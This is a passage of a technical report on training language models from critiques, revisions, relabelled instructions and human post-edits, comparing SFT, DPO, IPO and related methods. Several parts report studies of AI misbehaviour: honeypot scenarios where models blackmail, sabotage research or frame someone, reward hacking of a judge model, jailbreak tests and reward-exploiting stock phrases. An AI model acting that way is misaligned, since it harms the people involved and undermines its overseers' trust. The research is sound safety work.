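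Models given too much of this training scolded users or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red-teaming prompts. The reward model evidently gave such phrases high scores, so reinforcement learning made them more common. SFT on a fixed set of revisions can teach a model stock phrases that appear in its targets, but it does not search for new ones that score highly.

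None of this shows that a model learns more from preferences than from revisions. The second stage started from the model that the first had produced. Bai and colleagues designed the first stage to bring the model close to the desired behaviour, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration. The second stage also used human comparisons for helpfulness, close to a million additional prompts, and new answers sampled during training. A fair test would apply both objectives to the same starting model and use the same pairs of texts.

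### The original and its revision as a preference pair

Direct Principle Feedback trains a model with DPO directly on pairs of original and revised responses, with no ranking step. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* for a narrow task, in which a chatbot must avoid a topic named in its instructions and steer the conversation towards another. For instance, a bot for applicants to British universities should not bring up American ones. The title refers to "pink elephants" because telling a model not to mention a topic can make it more likely to do so.

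GPT-4 produced about 2,500 pairs of contrasting topics, such as Nike and Adidas. StableBeluga2, a 70-billion-parameter model, then planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot mentions the forbidden topic of each pair in its last reply. The same model criticised that reply and rewrote it without the topic. The researchers had to remove the plan from the prompt for this step, because the model tended to leave the topic in when the plan was included.

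A filter dropped conversations where the topic appeared before the last reply, was missing from the original reply, or remained in the revision. It measured similarity of wording and meaning, so it could also catch near-mentions. The filter could directly check whether the revision fixed the named fault because the fault is so easy to define, but it did not check whether the rest of the reply stayed the same. The full dataset had 162,000 conversations, and no topic pair appeared in both the training and test sets.

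Two chat models, OpenHermes 7B and 13B, then went through one pass of DPO training with $\beta = 0.5$, a fairly high value chosen to keep them close to their starting points. GPT-4 judged whether new replies mentioned the forbidden topic. On 200 replies, its verdicts matched one human annotator's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5% of the time. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned the topic, with margins of about one percentage point.

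| Model | No instruction about the topic | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no useful effect on OpenHermes. After training, it cut mentions by about half, nearly to the level of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. The first column barely changed, so the models had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid certain topics in general. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The improvement carried over to new topics, but the test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training ones. Castricato and colleagues left broader constraints, such as avoiding a whole category or two topics at once, to future work.

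The baselines do not include SFT on the revised replies. Castricato and colleagues explain that the conversations were undesirable to imitate because users in the dataset mention the forbidden topic. That is a weak reason, because SFT can compute its loss on the chatbot's last reply alone, and the filter had removed the topic from those replies. The experiment shows that DPO on revision pairs works for this task, but not whether the rejected reply was necessary.

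*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, came closer to a comparison. The researchers had Mistral 7B Instruct criticise and revise its own answers to Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. They then trained the plain Mistral 7B, using half of the prompts for SFT on the revisions, mixed with ordinary chat data, and the other half for DPO, with the revision preferred to the original answer. The table shows how many of ten held-out harmful requests each model handled without producing undesirable content. The "jailbreak" is a block of text written to make the model ignore its rules.

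| Training | Plain request | With a safety instruction | With a jailbreak | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on revisions | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| SFT on revisions, then DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline with SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Adding DPO changed none of the four scores. SFT had already reached the maximum in the first two columns. In the third, ten prompts are too few to reveal even a large difference. For example, models with true success rates of 35% and 65% would each have about a 15% chance of scoring exactly 5. The experiment suggests that SFT on revisions can supply most of the gain on direct requests, but it did not include a model trained on the revision pairs with DPO alone.

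Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* was trained with DPO on these pairs and on a general preference dataset. Its model card reports an average reward on held-out data of −9.9 for preferred answers and −14.5 for rejected ones. Negative rewards mean that both kinds of answer became less likely than under the reference model, which is likelihood displacement. The general preference data may account for some or all of it. Still, SFT on revisions probably leaves the harmful originals with a low probability, which is the condition for Ren's squeezing effect.

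### Small models as their own critics

Bai and colleagues' results suggested that critiques help small models more than large ones. But small models also write worse critiques and revisions, and SFT trains the model to reproduce the defects in those revisions along with the corrections.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3 8B. The model criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions, and SFT used about 10,000 of the revisions. The SFT model then answered each question twice, GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer, and DPO trained on about 5,000 such pairs. The share of harmful test requests that drew out harmful content fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with a drop of 0.2 in the first turn and a full point in the second.

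The final model also ended its answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang found that many revisions in the training data contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model seemed to have generalised into repeated sentences. DPO was unlikely to remove this repetition because both answers in a pair came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, so a fault they shared would rarely affect the choice. Zhang compared only the final model with the starting one, so the figures do not separate the effect of the revisions from that of DPO.

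Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to clean the revisions before SFT and the answer pairs before DPO. GPT-4o-mini removed loops, emojis and cut-off sentences, and was instructed not to make any answer more or less compliant. Training ran smoothly, and the DPO margin rose from 0.02 to 0.38, while the share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%.

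Zhang presents this as evidence that cleaning prevents the collapse, but the follow-up has no measurements of the trained model's answers, and a healthy margin is poor evidence about what a model will write. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language model with a billion parameters that learned to rank its self-generated safety pairs almost perfectly under DPO. Its freely written answers to harmful requests did not change at all. (Those pairs did not come from critiques.)

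A small model can be trained on small-model revisions without becoming repetitive. In Hugging Face's experiment, adding revisions to the SFT mixture raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38 with the smallest amount of revision data. A well-tuned chat model wrote the revisions and the model trained on them was its untuned counterpart, so the revisions may also have taught general conversational skill. Hugging Face also gave the chat model worked examples to stop it from opening with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which the trained model would have learned to reproduce.

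Some small models fail earlier, at the critique. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful prompts, without training any of them on the results. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their internal representations. The two models built on Llama then reduced harm substantially by revising their answers. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 had a problem with fidelity instead. It often identified the harm but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

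The differences may come as much from how the models were prepared as from the models themselves. Removing the refusal direction hardly affected the Llama models on other tests, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. Qwen could still classify harmful situations fairly well on multiple-choice questions. Constitutional AI's first stage depends on open-ended criticism and its second on multiple-choice judgements, so a model like this might produce usable preference labels but poor revisions.

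### From giving advice to acting alone

The tests so far mostly use prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on prompts much less like those used in training. They used "honeypots", fictional scenarios in which a model works autonomously and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average.

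The researchers first ran SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated the transcripts with an added instruction to weigh ethics and openness carefully, and removed the instruction before training. These answers explained why the model declined to misbehave, and the rate fell to about 3%.

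A quite different dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the model itself has nothing to decide and no tools to use. Claude drafted and improved the prompts, then answered them under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, by now a long document about Claude's intended character. Finally, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, which had taken about 85 million tokens with honeypot-like scenarios.

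Removing one step at a time shows that nearly all of the improvement came from the final rewriting of the answers. Without the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the error of the full result. Without the final rewriting, it was 19%, so training on the first drafts achieved almost nothing, even though they were written with an instruction to follow the constitution. Since the prompts, the trained model and the SFT procedure stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that training on principle-guided rewrites can change behaviour in situations unlike the training prompts.

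The experiment does not show which aspect of the rewrites caused the effect. The pipeline combines review and revision in one step, so the contribution of an explicit critique is unknown. Claude also did not rewrite the answers without the constitution for comparison, and a second draft might have helped for reasons unrelated to the principles. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the effect to better ethical reasoning in the answers. They mention that reinforcement learning on the same sets of prompts had similar effects. They do not report DPO with the draft as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one, although the pipeline produces those pairs.

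The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on honeypots seems to transfer less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots.

Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these evaluations is weak evidence about the effect of rewrites, because its training combined several methods. These included reinforcement learning in more varied settings and training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In a separate experiment, training on such documents and stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19% without any rewritten answers.

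Such documents can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. In an Anthropic experiment, models first trained on different specifications of their values learned different values from identical demonstrations. The benefit of the documents themselves is less certain. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about aligned AI affected behaviour close to the training material but made no measurable difference to models acting as agents.

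An experiment outside the Claude family gave a less encouraging result. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules. They trained it first on documents, then with SFT on answers the model had written with the constitution in view, and finally with reinforcement learning, using another model as judge. The model clearly learned the rules, including an arbitrary preference for certain cheeses, and gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as mathematics. On a test of agentic misbehaviour similar to Anthropic's, none of the three trained versions did better than the original model, and two did somewhat worse.

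Their SFT answers were filtered first drafts, like the advice data before its final rewriting step. That data barely helped Claude either, but the models, rules and amounts of data differ too much to conclude that rewriting would have improved their result. One version of the constitution gave no reason for its rules, one appealed to the document's authority, and one justified the rules by American interests. The choice made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues' claim that reasons matter more than actions is about reasoning in the training answers rather than in the constitution.

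## Hindsight relabelling: changing the instruction instead of the answer

Training on revisions requires good revisions, which the small models in the last section often could not produce. Hindsight relabelling avoids the need for revisions by keeping the flawed answer and changing the instruction so that the answer becomes a correct response. For example, if the reply to "answer this customer" is rude, the instruction is changed to "answer this customer rudely".

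### A robot that misses its target

The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), a reinforcement learning method for training machines to reach goals. Suppose a robot pushes a puck along a track marked from 0 to 10. The goal is 7, and a push earns a reward of 1 if it brings the puck to the goal and 0 otherwise. Three pushes move the puck from 1 to 4, and the attempt ends there. Every reward was 0, so the robot has nothing to learn from.

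*Advances in Experience Replay* (Tammineedi, Wan and Xu, 2018) describes the remedy as replacing the goal the robot was meant to achieve with the one it did achieve, then recomputing the reward. In the stored record of the last push, the puck starts at 3, is pushed right and ends at 4, with a goal of 7 and a reward of 0. The method adds a copy in which the goal is 4 and the reward is 1. The replacement goal can be any position the puck reached later in the same attempt, according to *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), so one failed attempt can supply several successful examples. *ARCHER* (2018) credits the resulting mix of successes and failures with overcoming the shortage of rewards.

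No relabelled record shows the puck reaching 7. But the same network handles every goal, and pushing right is the correct move for both 4 and 7, so what it learns about reaching 4 can help it reach 7.

For a language model, the instruction corresponds to the goal and the answer to where the puck stopped. The analogy is imperfect because a robot may well need to reach 4 some day, but hardly anyone wants rude or mistaken answers, so relabelled failures are useful only if they also teach the model something about good answers.

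### "Generate a wrong answer to this problem"

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models as Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. The model receives the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" with a question, and samples an answer. A script checks the answer against the answer key and, if the answer is wrong, replaces "correct" with "wrong" in the instruction. The training string for the flawed Apollo answer would be "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", followed by the question and the claim that all three men walked on the Moon.

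Most of the loss is the SFT loss on the answer, given the new instruction. A second term penalises the model if the answer is just as likely after other prompts in the same batch. With $y_i$ for the answer, $x_i$ for its question and $g_i$ for its instruction, the term is

$$-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid g_i, x_i)}{\sum_k \pi_\theta(y_i \mid g_k, x_k)}$$

With two prompts in the batch, the loss term is 0.69 for an answer that has probability 0.20 after both its own prompt and the other one. If its probability after the other prompt falls to 0.05, the loss term falls to 0.22. A third term keeps the sampled answers varied. At test time the model gets the "correct" instruction.

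Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-large, a small model from 2022, on 12 reasoning tasks. Accuracy averaged 68% with HIR, 64% with SFT on the answer key, 56% with SFT on only the correct sampled answers, and 35% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Keeping the failures therefore added about 12 points compared with filtering them out. More than half of that gain came from two tasks that involve tracking balls while five or seven people swap them. The model did so poorly on these before training that filtering left few correct answers to learn from.

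Ten of the tasks were multiple choice, which probably makes the method look better than it would on open-ended tasks. If a question has three options, knowing that (A) is wrong leaves only two, but knowing that an essay is wrong rules out almost nothing. On the two tasks without options, HIR beat filtering at counting objects (65% to 57%), and both scored 3% at sorting words. HIR also uses only a verdict of correct or wrong, with no critique.

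### A bad answer and a good one in the same string

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers in each training string. A typical string contains the question, "a bad answer is:", the worse answer, "a good answer is:", and the better answer. Other strings reverse the order or use different phrases. The SFT loss covers both answers but not the feedback phrases around them. (One passage in the paper restricts the average to the last answer, which would exclude the bad answer in the typical string above.) Since the two answers are often similar, the model could succeed by copying the first, so the method randomly hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens. At test time the prompt has a positive label such as "good" and no bad answer.

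Chain of Hindsight therefore does show the model better answers, so it is only partly a relabelling method. It also loses the benefit of training on the model's own text, because Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on existing datasets of other models' answers that people had compared. The feedback consisted of fixed phrases chosen according to the ratings, although the format would allow free-form critiques.

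Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to those of a model trained with SFT on the better answers by 44% to 28%; the rest were ties. They also preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, by 45% to 31%. The most informative comparison was with a model that also trained on labelled good and bad answers, but with only one answer per string. Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight by 42% to 30%, so putting both answers in the same string probably helps.

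The wording of the feedback mattered much less. When Liu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only plain good and bad labels, 74% of comparisons were ties, and the full method won about 15% and lost about 11%. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT at small model sizes and overtook it only with larger models, perhaps because small models can't make much use of the labels.

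### The critique as the instruction

The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) uses the critique as the label. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the critique $c$ between two special markers, followed by the question $x$ and the answer $y$ that had received that critique. The loss is the SFT loss with the critique in the prompt, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. At test time, they put praise between the markers, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning".

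Training on pairs of this kind has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that produced the answers and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic responds to $y$ with $c$. This is the posterior from the argument for ILF, with a particular critique in place of "good". ILF had to approximate the posterior with revisions, but FCP doesn't, because the answers that received a given critique are already samples from the posterior for that critique.

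In the Apollo example, the revision started with a probability of 0.05, the flawed original with 0.60 and all other answers with 0.35. Suppose a reader praises the revision 90% of the time, the original 10% of the time (when the error slips past) and other answers 20% of the time. Multiplying each probability by its praise rate gives 0.045, 0.060 and 0.070, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40. Asking for praise makes the revision about five times as likely, but the flawed original is still more likely than the revision.

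A perfect critic would remove the flawed answer. Luo and colleagues prove that asking the model for an answer that earns praise would then yield only correct answers, in the same proportions as the original model gave them. SFT on the model's correct samples has the same optimum, so there is little reason to expect this first stage to beat simple filtering. An answer that the original model never gives would still have zero probability.

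A second stage repeats the process with new answers. The model is asked for an answer that would earn praise, a critic responds, and training pairs the answer with the critique it received instead of the requested praise. As in the puck example, a failed attempt at one goal becomes a correct example of another, in this case a request for an answer that would draw that criticism.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with critiques from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They compared FCP with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

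| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| SFT on correct samples | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| SFT on correct samples, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

FCP did slightly worse than filtering after the first stage, as the mathematics would suggest, and matched the best reinforcement learning results after the second. Training the model to write the same critiques, instead of conditioning on them, cut the average mathematics score to 9.1%.

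The model clearly learned to follow the labels. On MATH-500, the first-stage model scored 68.5% when the prompt asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when it asked for one that would earn a scathing review, compared with 63.8% before training. A label that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%. Training on bad answers evidently doesn't have to make the good ones worse, as long as the model can tell from the prompt which kind to produce.

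Some labels were harmful, however. Short answers were praised for concision, and training on them produced still shorter ones, so Luo and colleagues had to remove labels about length. Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored FCP's answers lower than GRPO's, although accuracy was about the same. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking, where a model exploits biases in the judge's scoring. That is plausible, but a lower score doesn't establish it.

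### Asking for better answers than the model has seen

In HIR and FCP, distribution mismatch is small because every target is the model's own text. The only mismatch comes from the instruction, since the model may have been asked for an answer that would earn praise, while training pairs the answer it wrote with criticism. Neither method revises the answers, so they add no new mistakes.

In hindsight relabelling, fidelity depends on whether the label is true. If a critic praises the accuracy of an answer that dates the Apollo 11 landing to 21 July, training teaches the model to give that wrong date when asked for an accurate answer. Careless labelling would have the same effect. Three of the templates printed in the Chain of Hindsight paper attach the bad label to the better answer, though these may be misprints.

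The label also has to make sense for new prompts. "Collins stayed in orbit" describes one answer to one question, and a user asking about Apollo 12 can't ask for its opposite. General praise works with any question but carries much less information. Luo and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to describe answers using only adjectives and adverbs, without saying where they went wrong. Their results therefore apply to general assessments such as "correct but too long", and don't show whether a model can learn from specific corrections in this way. Casual remarks like those of an ordinary user also worked, though the average score was 2.5 points lower than with reviewer-style feedback.

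The larger drawback is that pure relabelling never shows the model a better answer than it wrote. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that these methods use feedback as a goal in hindsight, not as a step towards a second attempt. If every answer the model wrote drew some criticism, asking it for an answer that earns only praise would be asking for something outside its training data. Luo and colleagues argue that a model's general knowledge of language can make up for the missing examples. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing only bananas on tables and men on surfboards.

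Their experiment tests this only weakly. For the first stage, they sampled eight answers per question and dropped questions where all eight were right or all were wrong. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining question, so half of the training answers were correct. Their claim that FCP needs no verifier or filtering also needs qualifying, because they selected answers by correctness and GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer when it wrote its critiques.

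A model trained to follow labels will also follow bad ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training and prompting with language feedback, warns that models trained with critiques in the prompt may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. The 17.1% score under harsh labels was the intended result of the training, but it also means that anyone who controls the label can make the model perform much worse.

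### Lowering only the tokens that the critique singles out

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, object that hindsight training still raises the probability of bad answers, and that some of this may leak into ordinary use. Their alternative, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), uses the critique to locate the faulty words. It computes the probability of each token in the flawed answer twice, once with the real critique $c^-$ in the prompt and once with invented praise $c^+$. CUT flags a token if

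$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c^-) > \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c^+)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets how large the difference must be. In the Apollo answer, suppose "All" has probability 0.50 with the critique about Collins and 0.20 with the praise. With $\lambda = 1.2$ the threshold is 0.24, so CUT flags the token. The word "landed" in the first sentence might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94. Its threshold is 1.13, which no probability can exceed, so CUT leaves it alone. Several methods from 2026 also score the model's own answer in the light of feedback, and a later section covers them.

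Unflagged tokens get the ordinary SFT loss, computed from the prompt without any critique. Each flagged token gets a loss that falls as the token becomes less likely:

$$-\alpha\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c^-)^{\gamma} \log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty, and tokens that are more likely under the critique get a larger penalty. With both constants at 1, and a probability of 0.60 for "All" from the prompt alone, the loss is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. Lowering that probability to 0.10 reduces the loss to 0.05. CUT also adds a hindsight loss on flawed answers, with the critique in the prompt, and an SFT loss on satisfactory answers. The trained model needs no label at test time.

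Penalising whole answers works badly because most words in a bad answer are fine, and penalising them all damages the model's general ability to write. A version of CUT that penalised every token of the flawed answers failed to converge. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, a model trained to make whole rejected answers less likely lost to Chain of Hindsight by 62% to 21%, a larger margin than for plain SFT.

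CUT's test can miss errors that run over several words. Once a sentence has begun "All three crew members", the words "walked on the surface" may be about equally likely with either prompt. CUT would then train the model to finish the false sentence. The penalty makes "All" less likely, but the data doesn't include the correct replacement, "Neil".

### Hindsight, revisions and CUT on the same data

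Xu and colleagues compared these methods on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B. Their comparison included SFT on revisions, as in ILF, and DPO with the revision preferred to the original. In each case, the model being trained wrote the revisions. In the table, the instruction columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The summary columns show ROUGE scores, which measure overlap in wording with reference summaries.

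| Training | Instructions, plain model | Instructions, chat model | Summaries, plain model | Summaries, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% | 10.9 | 23.4 |
| Hindsight | 10.2% | 36.7% | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| SFT on revisions | 4.0% | 79.3% | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| DPO on originals and revisions | 3.1% | 83.2% | 10.8 | 28.2 |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% | 39.9 | 40.1 |

The hindsight row is the best evidence here on whether a model can extrapolate from flawed answers to good ones. All 1,317 answers in the instruction data were flawed, so the hindsight model was never trained on an answer that deserved praise. After this training, the chat model's win rate fell by more than half. The 10,827 summary examples included satisfactory ones, and on that task hindsight beat both methods that used revisions. The tasks and measures also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests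 that hindsight relabelling needs some good answers among the bad. The answers also came from existing datasets rather than from the model being trained, which removes one of the method's main advantages.

The two middle rows compare SFT and DPO, this report's two main methods, on the same revisions. DPO did better at instruction following with the chat model, and SFT did better at summarisation with both models. The plain model could barely summarise, and DPO did not improve its summaries. This fits the two losses, because only SFT directly rewards the features that make the revision a summary. The plain model's own revisions were probably poor, which would have limited both methods.

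CUT came first in every column, but the source of its advantage is less clear. Removing the loss that contains the token test lowered the chat model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 52.6% to 39.0%, the same score as the hindsight baseline. Because that loss both penalises flagged tokens and imitates all the others, removing it doesn't separate the two effects. For the plain model, which started at 1.9%, much of the gain may come from imitating answers to instructions.

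CUT also depends on critiques that point out faults. It worked less well with the judgements in UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 feedback, because these mostly praised the answers. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new critiques of the same answers. With 1,000 instructions, CUT beat DPO on the instruction test by 38 points for one starting model and 23 for another. The new critiques may explain part of the gap, since DPO was trained on pairs ranked only by the old scores.

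Training on the chat model's own answers brought no clear benefit. One round of CUT on 1,000 of these answers, with critiques from GPT-4, gave a win rate of 89.8%, below the 90.7% from the ready-made data, although the paper's text describes the first round as better. The win rate peaked at 91.7% after four rounds and dropped in the fifth. Stronger models had little room to improve on this test. With Llama 3 8B, CUT raised the win rate only from 93.8% to 94.1%.

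## Human edits used both as targets and as preferences

Xu and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on revisions by the model they were training, but many products already collect revisions from people. Translators correct machine translations before publication, and people who ask an assistant for an email often rewrite the draft before sending it. Editors seldom write a critique, but their changes show what they objected to. The person who objects to the text also revises it, so nobody else has to interpret the objection.

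An edit gives a developer a target and a preference at once, so one dataset can test both routes.

### Corrected translations as training data

Berger and colleagues argue that corrections of machine translations, known as post-edits, may be more reliable than ordinary comparisons. In an ordinary comparison, a rater picks between two finished translations, which is hard if one reads better and the other is closer to the source. They cite Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), who found that raters agreed less when they ranked pairs of translations than when they scored single translations out of five. A post-editor revises a translation to improve it, so the order of the two versions is already known.

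The data came from two public competitions in correcting machine translation, which supplied 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software localisation. Each example has a source text, a machine translation and a person's correction. Editors left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones.

The model was Tower-Base, a multilingual language model with no training in following instructions. Berger and colleagues trained it in five ways:

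- SFT on the post-edits
- a preference loss on the pairs
- the sum of the two losses
- SFT followed by the preference loss
- SFT followed by the sum

### A preference loss with a fixed margin

Their preference loss was identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO instead sets a target for the margin $m$, and its loss rises again if training overshoots:

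$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The margin $m$ is the same as in DPO.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO because of what DPO does when the data always favour the same answer. DPO assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends on a difference in reward, and only an infinite difference makes that chance 100%. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and raters always choose the first. DPO then drives the first answer towards 1 and the second towards 0, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the constant that should keep the model near its starting point has no effect on where it ends up. With IPO the first answer settles at 0.62 if $\beta = 1$ and at 0.993 if $\beta = 0.1$. Post-edits are data of this kind, because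 the corrected text wins every time training returns to a pair. (The experiments in the IPO paper used toy problems with three or four options, not language models.)

Berger and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the target margin 5. To reach it, the odds of the edit against the draft must grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. In the Apollo example, the flawed answer began 12 times as likely as the revision, so reaching the target would make the revision about 12 times as likely as the flawed answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 1, the odds grow by a factor of only 2.7, and the flawed answer stays more than four times as likely as the revision. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that IPO reverses a wrong ranking only if its margin is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias.

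Using a single target margin for every pair is also rather crude. If a draft and its edit differ only in their last three tokens, each of those tokens must contribute about 1.7 on average, whereas 0.17 each is enough if they differ over thirty tokens. Berger and colleagues suspect that the best margin depends on how much the two texts share, but leave the question to future work.

### German and Russian

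The table shows scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations. This version uses the source text but no reference translation, and higher scores are better.

| Text or training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base, no further training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
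| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| SFT and IPO losses added | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then both losses added | 97.57 | 94.76 |

In German, IPO alone did at least as well as SFT. The difference in the table is not statistically significant, but IPO did better on a second metric, MetricX (0.95 against 1.18 for SFT, where lower is better). In Russian, IPO alone did poorly. It gained about 8 points, compared with 28 for SFT, and its translations remained far worse than the machine translations it was trained to avoid.

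Tower-Base could already translate into German, but when asked for Russian, it often translated the instruction instead of the source text. Re-ranking the post-edit above the machine translation was of little use in Russian, because neither was close to being the model's most likely output. Suppose that for some sentence the translated instruction has a probability of 0.90, the machine translation 0.06 and the post-edit 0.04. IPO can reach its target margin by moving the last two to 0.001 and 0.099. The post-edit is then 99 times as likely as the machine translation and the loss is zero, but the model still translates the instruction, because Berger and colleagues had it pick the most likely token at each step. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) notes the same weakness in DPO.

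IPO also had less usable data than SFT. Where the editor changed nothing, the two texts are identical, so the margin is always zero and the pair has no effect on training. That left IPO with 4,027 Russian examples, while SFT could use all 9,290. More edited pairs would probably not have made IPO work, since nothing in the loss favours the edit over the translated instruction.

SFT had the opposite weakness. It made the post-edits more likely, but also the faulty drafts, which it never trained on. In Russian the drafts gained more. Among test pairs where the editor had changed something, Tower-Base assigned the edit a higher probability than the draft 59.5% of the time before SFT and 57.2% afterwards, a change within the margin of error. So SFT taught the model to translate into Russian but not what the editors disliked. The model trained with SFT and then both losses together reached 68.4%,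 but still ranked almost a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

In German, IPO lowered the probability of both the drafts and the edits, with a larger drop for the drafts. This likelihood displacement seems to have been benign, since the translations improved.

The best results in both languages came from SFT followed by the combined loss. For German, using the combined loss from the start did about as well. For Russian, it scored about the same as SFT alone, and adding a separate SFT stage first improved the score further. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the best Russian model made ten passes over the data in its second stage and the model trained with SFT and then IPO made only two. Berger and colleagues also decided when to stop training by the score on XCOMET-XL, a close relative of the metric in the table, which favours models that score well on this family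 of metrics. They report no human ratings, but MetricX puts the Russian models in nearly the same order, which reduces this concern.

How a developer runs SFT affects the results of later preference training. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), a lower SFT learning rate improved Llama 3 and Mistral models moderately after SFT and considerably more after preference training, with the DPO settings unchanged. Those experiments did not concern edits, but a lower SFT learning rate is easy to try.

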